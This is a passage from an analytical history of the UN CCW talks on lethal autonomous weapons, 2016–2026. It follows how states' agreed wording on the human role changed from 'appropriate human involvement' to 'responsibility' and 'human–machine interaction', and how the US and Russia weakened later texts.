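Wareham called the phrase "awkward" and the recommendations "unambitious". Ray Acheson also called the recommendations "unambitious" in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* (2016), because a group meant to explore options would not match the pace of the technology or the urgency of keeping meaningful human control. Writing for Reaching Critical Will, Acheson saw a different solution emerging from the talks, in which human control over critical functions would separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. That would have combined Article 36's term with the ICRC's, but the agreed phrase contains neither.

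The critics could also point out that many governments already accepted the word "control". The ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) describes broad agreement among government experts that states must retain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control. Only the adjective varies in that list, as it did for New Zealand. The compromise therefore settled the adjective, on which many states were flexible, and gave up the noun, on which most of them agreed. Biontino himself had reported wide support for human control in 2014 and 2015.

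Two UN special rapporteurs had been much bolder that February, when they recommended a prohibition on autonomous weapons that "require no meaningful human control". But they were writing in their own names, and Biontino needed everyone's consent. The United States was willing to keep discussing meaningful human control, but it repeated its preference for "judgment" and argued that no "one size fits all" standard existed. India had doubts about the concept, and Russia asked what it meant. On the last afternoon Russia still called more formal talks "premature", given the "divergent and conflicting positions" it had heard. Cuba, which wanted a ban, accepted the text "in the spirit of it being a compromise". A sentence requiring meaningful human control probably would not have survived that session, and its failure might have defeated the proposal for a GGE too.

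Crootof offers a more principled defence of vague wording, arguing that states often find it easier to agree on a loose principle first and work out its content later. IHL already bans weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", itself an imprecise phrase, and flexible terms can adapt as technology changes. However, she was defending "meaningful human control", and the terms she had in mind also rule out extreme developments. "Appropriate human involvement" is flexible, but as the states used it in April 2016 it did not prohibit anything, so her argument supports it much more as the name of a topic than as a rule.

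The critics had reason to worry that the topic would remain only a subject for discussion. Two attendees wrote in Just Security that broad discussions suit states that want to learn, while narrow ones suit states that want to regulate, and that these talks had been "exceedingly broad". The recommendations kept the talks broad. They also asked the new group for a working definition, although Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian lawyer, had told delegates on Tuesday that states usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty negotiations. A government that wanted to delay a treaty could spend years debating the definition.

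Biontino was more hopeful, telling the closing session that the agreement "shows we are moving forward and can now concentrate on substance". He did not say which term he preferred. Germany was on the Campaign's 2015 list of states interested in meaningful human control, so he was not using his position as chair to replace that term with one his own government had been promoting. He seems to have acted as a broker, judging the wording by whether delegations would accept it.

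### The preparatory committee

On 1 September 2016 Biontino presented his report to the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to Roele, he noted that some states had distanced themselves from fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist. Roele also describes widespread support for the proposed GGE.

Campaigners had by then become warmer about the April text. Human Rights Watch (2016) thanked Biontino for his "valuable work" and said it was "very pleased" that states had agreed on recommendations. It regarded the new GGE as crucial, though it still wanted a sixth CCW protocol banning the weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) even quoted the awkward phrase about appropriate human involvement. Its speaker reminded delegates that the coalition agreed on the "critical importance" of hearing views on the subject, and called it a key topic for the GGE, which many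 states had wanted to meet for six weeks over 2017 and 2018. Every government in the room in April had accepted the phrase, and campaigners could now cite it when they asked for time to discuss the question, though it did not oblige any government to keep control over an attack.

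## What did the later expert group take from his framing?

In December 2016, at the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, states set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and based its mandate on the recommendations they had agreed under Biontino in April. The group took over most of the topics in those recommendations but dropped their phrase for the human role, "appropriate human involvement". In 2018 it wrote about human "responsibility" instead, and in 2019 it added "human–machine interaction".

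### The mandate

States created the group in Decision 1 of the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). They gave it ten days of meetings in 2017, told it to adhere to "the agreed recommendations" in document CCW/CONF.V/2, and named Amandeep Singh Gill of India as its chair. A year later they added ten days for 2018, bringing the total to four working weeks, though many states had wanted six.

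The report on the 2016 meeting (CCW/CONF.V/2) contains Biontino's account of the debate and, in an annex, the recommendations that states agreed. The Review Conference required the group to follow the recommendations but only took note of the chairs' reports from 2014 to 2016, adding that the chairs had submitted them "under their own responsibility". What Biontino wrote in his report about "meaningful human control" therefore did not bind the group.

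The 2018 mandate was looser. According to the United Nations record of the November 2017 annual meeting, it required the group to work "consistent with CCW/CONF.V/2" and did not mention the recommendations. The phrase is better read as covering only the recommendations, rather than Biontino's whole report, because the same sentence refers back to Decision 1, which singles them out.

The recommendations shaped the group's agenda. In April 2016 states had asked for options "taking into account all proposals—past, present and future", as quoted in Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The agenda in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) has an item on possible options "taking into account past, present and future proposals" and another on the characteristics of the weapons,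 which the recommendations had also asked for. In 2018 delegations raised risks including arms races, proliferation, hacking and a lower threshold for using force, all of which were on the 2016 list.

The group also kept the chair's text separate from the agreed text, but swapped which was the main document. In 2016 the chair's report was the main document and the agreed text was an annex. The GGE had to adopt its report by consensus, so in 2018 the agreed text became the report, and Gill's summary of the debate went into an annex "prepared under the Chairperson's responsibility".

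### Human responsibility, 2018

The annual meeting of November 2017 welcomed the conclusions of the group's first report. The 2018 agenda included "further consideration of the human element in the use of lethal force". This wording resembles the 2016 phrase about involvement "with regard to lethal force", but it has no adjective, and "element" is even vaguer than "involvement".

That August the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", which it affirmed "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Under principle (b), people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons systems, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system".

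This was firmer than the 2016 text, in which states had affirmed only that views on human involvement were important. States now agreed that people remain accountable, which settled part of what they had earlier called the "issue" of delegating lethal force. They did not agree that people must also make the decision to attack. An officer who leaves a ship's gun in automatic mode for three weeks is still responsible for what it hits on the twentieth day, even if she did not know what it would fire at.

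The group came closer to the question of control in another part of its conclusions. It said that human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon", but only if this was necessary for compliance with IHL and "to the extent possible or feasible". Biontino had opened the 2016 meeting by describing the "possibility of human intervention" as common ground. States left those words out of the meeting's recommendations, but two years later they accepted the idea in this qualified form.

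An anti-tank artillery system that delegations discussed in 2018 helps to explain the caution. Its crew choose only the target area. Each warhead contains two munitions with heat and radar sensors that can scan an area 200 metres across. The munitions attack a target if they detect one and otherwise destroy themselves. Nobody can call them off after release. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states, so a strict rule that someone must be able to intervene would have ruled out a weapon those states considered lawful.

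Gill organised the discussion around what he called a "sunrise slide", a diagram of the points at which people interact with a weapon. Its final form ran from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and use, to assessment afterwards. Delegations could therefore discuss what people should do at each stage without first choosing between "control" and "judgment".

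He also listed the terms that delegations had used and left the choice open. His list had six qualifiers, including "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient", and eight nouns, including "control", "judgment", "involvement" and "responsibility". The 2016 compromise was one of the 48 possible pairs and had no special status. For principle (b), the group took "responsibility" from the list and used no qualifier.

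In his own summary, Gill wrote that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept" for the discussions, but the ten principles do not require human control over a weapon or an attack. Biontino's 2015 report and the 2016 recommendations had differed in much the same way.

Austria, Brazil and Chile went further and proposed negotiating a treaty. A negotiating mandate under discussion that year would have aimed "to ensure human control over the critical functions" of these weapons, the combination of terms that Acheson had seen emerging in 2016. The group recorded it as one option among several, alongside the view that existing law was enough.

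### Human–machine interaction, 2019

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the group in 2019. That year, the group dropped the word "possible" from the title of the principles and added an eleventh principle, the only new paragraph, as Article 36 (2019) pointed out. Under the new principle (c), human–machine interaction "should ensure" that any use of these weapons complies with international law, in particular IHL. The interaction "may take various forms" and may occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. Its "quality and extent" depend on factors such as the operational context and what the weapon can do.

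| | Recommendations, April 2016 | Principle (b), 2018 | Principle (c), 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "involvement" | "responsibility" | "human–machine interaction" |
| Standard | "appropriate" | none | enough for compliance with international law |
| Applies to | "lethal force" | decisions on using weapons systems | potential use of weapons based on the new technologies |
| When | unstated | "entire life cycle" | "various stages" |
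| What states affirmed | views on it are important | it "must be retained" | it "should ensure" lawful use |

The two principles, like the 2016 text, do not contain the word "meaningful" or mention individual attacks. In both years states also treated the human role separately from the definition of the weapon. Biontino's programme for 2016 had placed "meaningful human control" and competing terms under the working definition, so on this point the GGE followed the recommendations rather than his agenda.

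Principle (c) improves on the 2016 phrase by giving the human role a purpose. Critics can now ask whether human interaction with a weapon is enough to keep its use lawful. In 2016, Switzerland had wanted IHL compliance to be the purpose of human control. But a government convinced that its software can follow the law may conclude that very little interaction is needed during an attack.

The group left "human control" out of the new principle, although most states would have accepted it. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the majority kept using the term, while Australia and the United States criticised it as open to conflicting interpretations. The final report omits it as a stand-alone phrase "at the insistence of the US delegation". The principles do mention a "responsible chain of human command and control", but this refers to the military hierarchy within which a weapon operates.

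*While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019) is a campaigner's account of the last session, which ended at 3:08 a.m. Acheson also names France, Russia and the United Kingdom as opponents of the term. France's opposition to using it in the UN report was odd, since its armed forces minister had said in a speech that year that the country would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that could "escape any form of human control".

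Gjorgjinski's own account, in the United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), is more neutral. Many delegations argued that meaningful human control was necessary for compliance with IHL, he wrote, but they did not agree on an understanding of human control that everyone found useful. When he described what a future instrument might require, he wrote "meaningful (or another adjective) human control", leaving the choice of adjective open four years after the Swiss had complained about the adjectives.

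The ICRC (2019) welcomed the added principle. The CCW's members endorsed all eleven principles that November, but according to the Arms Control Association they could not agree to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument. France and Germany presented the list elsewhere as "11 Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", under what they called a political declaration. That title made the list sound like a set of rules for weapons. The GGE had more modestly affirmed the principles without prejudging the result of its later discussions.

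### Did the wording come from Biontino?

The mandate shows that the group started from the recommendations, but not that it took its wording from them. The wording suggests other sources, since none of the eleven principles uses "involvement" or applies "appropriate" to the human role.

The consensus rule explains much of what is missing from the report. If one government can block a report and the United States will not accept "human control", the phrase will not appear, no matter who drafted the text or what states agreed in 2016. But the rule does not explain why the group chose "responsibility" and "interaction" when Gill had listed several other nouns. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom were still suggesting alternatives in 2019, including "human involvement".

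Older national positions explain more of the two principles than his framing does. In 2015 the United States and Israel held that people exercise their role throughout a weapon's life, not only when it attacks. That idea appears in both principles but not in the 2016 phrase on human involvement. On this point the GGE moved closer to the United States and further from Article 36, which wanted a fresh judgment for each attack.

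The nearest source for principle (c), however, is the GGE's own work under Gill. In 2018 the group called for more discussion of "the extent and quality of the human-machine interaction" in the phases of a weapon's life cycle, and the new principle uses almost the same words. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin also trace the term's prominence in 2019 to the stages the group explored the year before. Gjorgjinski then helped turn the idea into a principle. He added three days of informal sessions to the seven official days, and before one of these sessions, in June, he circulated a paper suggesting that some of the draft conclusions could become new guiding principles.

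Chairs had some discretion even over disputed language. According to Acheson, legal reviews of weapons also came under attack in 2019, and Gjorgjinski kept them in the draft because they had wide support. Acheson argued that human control had at least as much support, but it disappeared from the draft early and never returned. The comparison is a little unfair to Gjorgjinski, because he could defend weapons reviews if their critics were prepared to give way, whereas the United States would not give way on human control.

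The successive drafts, showing which delegation made each change, would answer much of this. If Gill's first draft of the principles contained "appropriate human involvement" and a delegation struck it out, Biontino's compromise was the starting point and was dropped because the group decided by consensus. If Gill began with "responsibility", the compromise probably had little influence on him. The drafts would also show whether the United States proposed the life-cycle language or accepted it from the chair.

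It is also unclear whether anyone cited the 2016 phrase, "appropriate human involvement", when "human control" ran into trouble. Every state in the room in April 2016 had accepted the phrase, so it was an obvious fallback. Acheson describes Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa trying to save "human control", but mentions nobody who proposed returning to the earlier wording. Acheson's account is not a transcript, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that few delegates thought the phrase worth defending.

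### The 2026 text and the Seventh Review Conference

By 2026 the talks had changed chairs again but still required consensus. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands led the group for three years, revising a "rolling text" between meetings. This draft set out elements for a possible instrument. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes him presenting another round of changes in January. On 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that US and Russian objections had put agreement in doubt.

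The group reached agreement, and a United Nations transcript from the following week records congratulations to in den Bosch on "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". But the United States and Russia had first secured large cuts, according to a Washington Post investigation that drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Its main finding, as summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), was that the two countries forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

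A fuller summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), lists other deletions, including requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that states take ethics into account. The changes came on the last day, in a closed session with the UN's cameras off. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

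The provision on reviewing targets was closer to Article 36's original demand than anything in the guiding principles, because it required a person to check a target before a strike. Predictability had been on Biontino's programme in 2016, but by 2026 the United States and Russia would not accept it. Yet the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to several of those deleted, so the American delegation was resisting international language that resembled its own government's policy. By late September, the Pentagon had still not published its update of the directive.

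States met for the Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, and had to decide what to do with the text. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. He supports a treaty, and his account follows the draft almost hour by hour through the last night. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still had states agreeing to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

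The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 reports the same outcome in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). States did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol. The group will continue drafting until 2028 and is to recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

This closely resembles April 2016, when states settled for "involvement" to get a text everyone could accept. It also resembles August 2019. Three chairs from three countries presided over these texts, and each time a few governments had the stronger word removed or kept it out. That makes it hard to blame the weak wording of 2016 mainly on Biontino. In 2026, though, states required the group to draft an instrument, whereas in 2016 they had asked it only to explore options.

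The campaigners' phrase remained in use outside the agreed texts. On 18 November, while the conference was still sitting, the ICRC warned that states had to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". In 2016 it had not insisted on any one adjective, but it now used "meaningful" in its headline. It called for control over "the use of force", the words that follow "human judgment" in the American directive, and did not revive Article 36's "over individual attacks".
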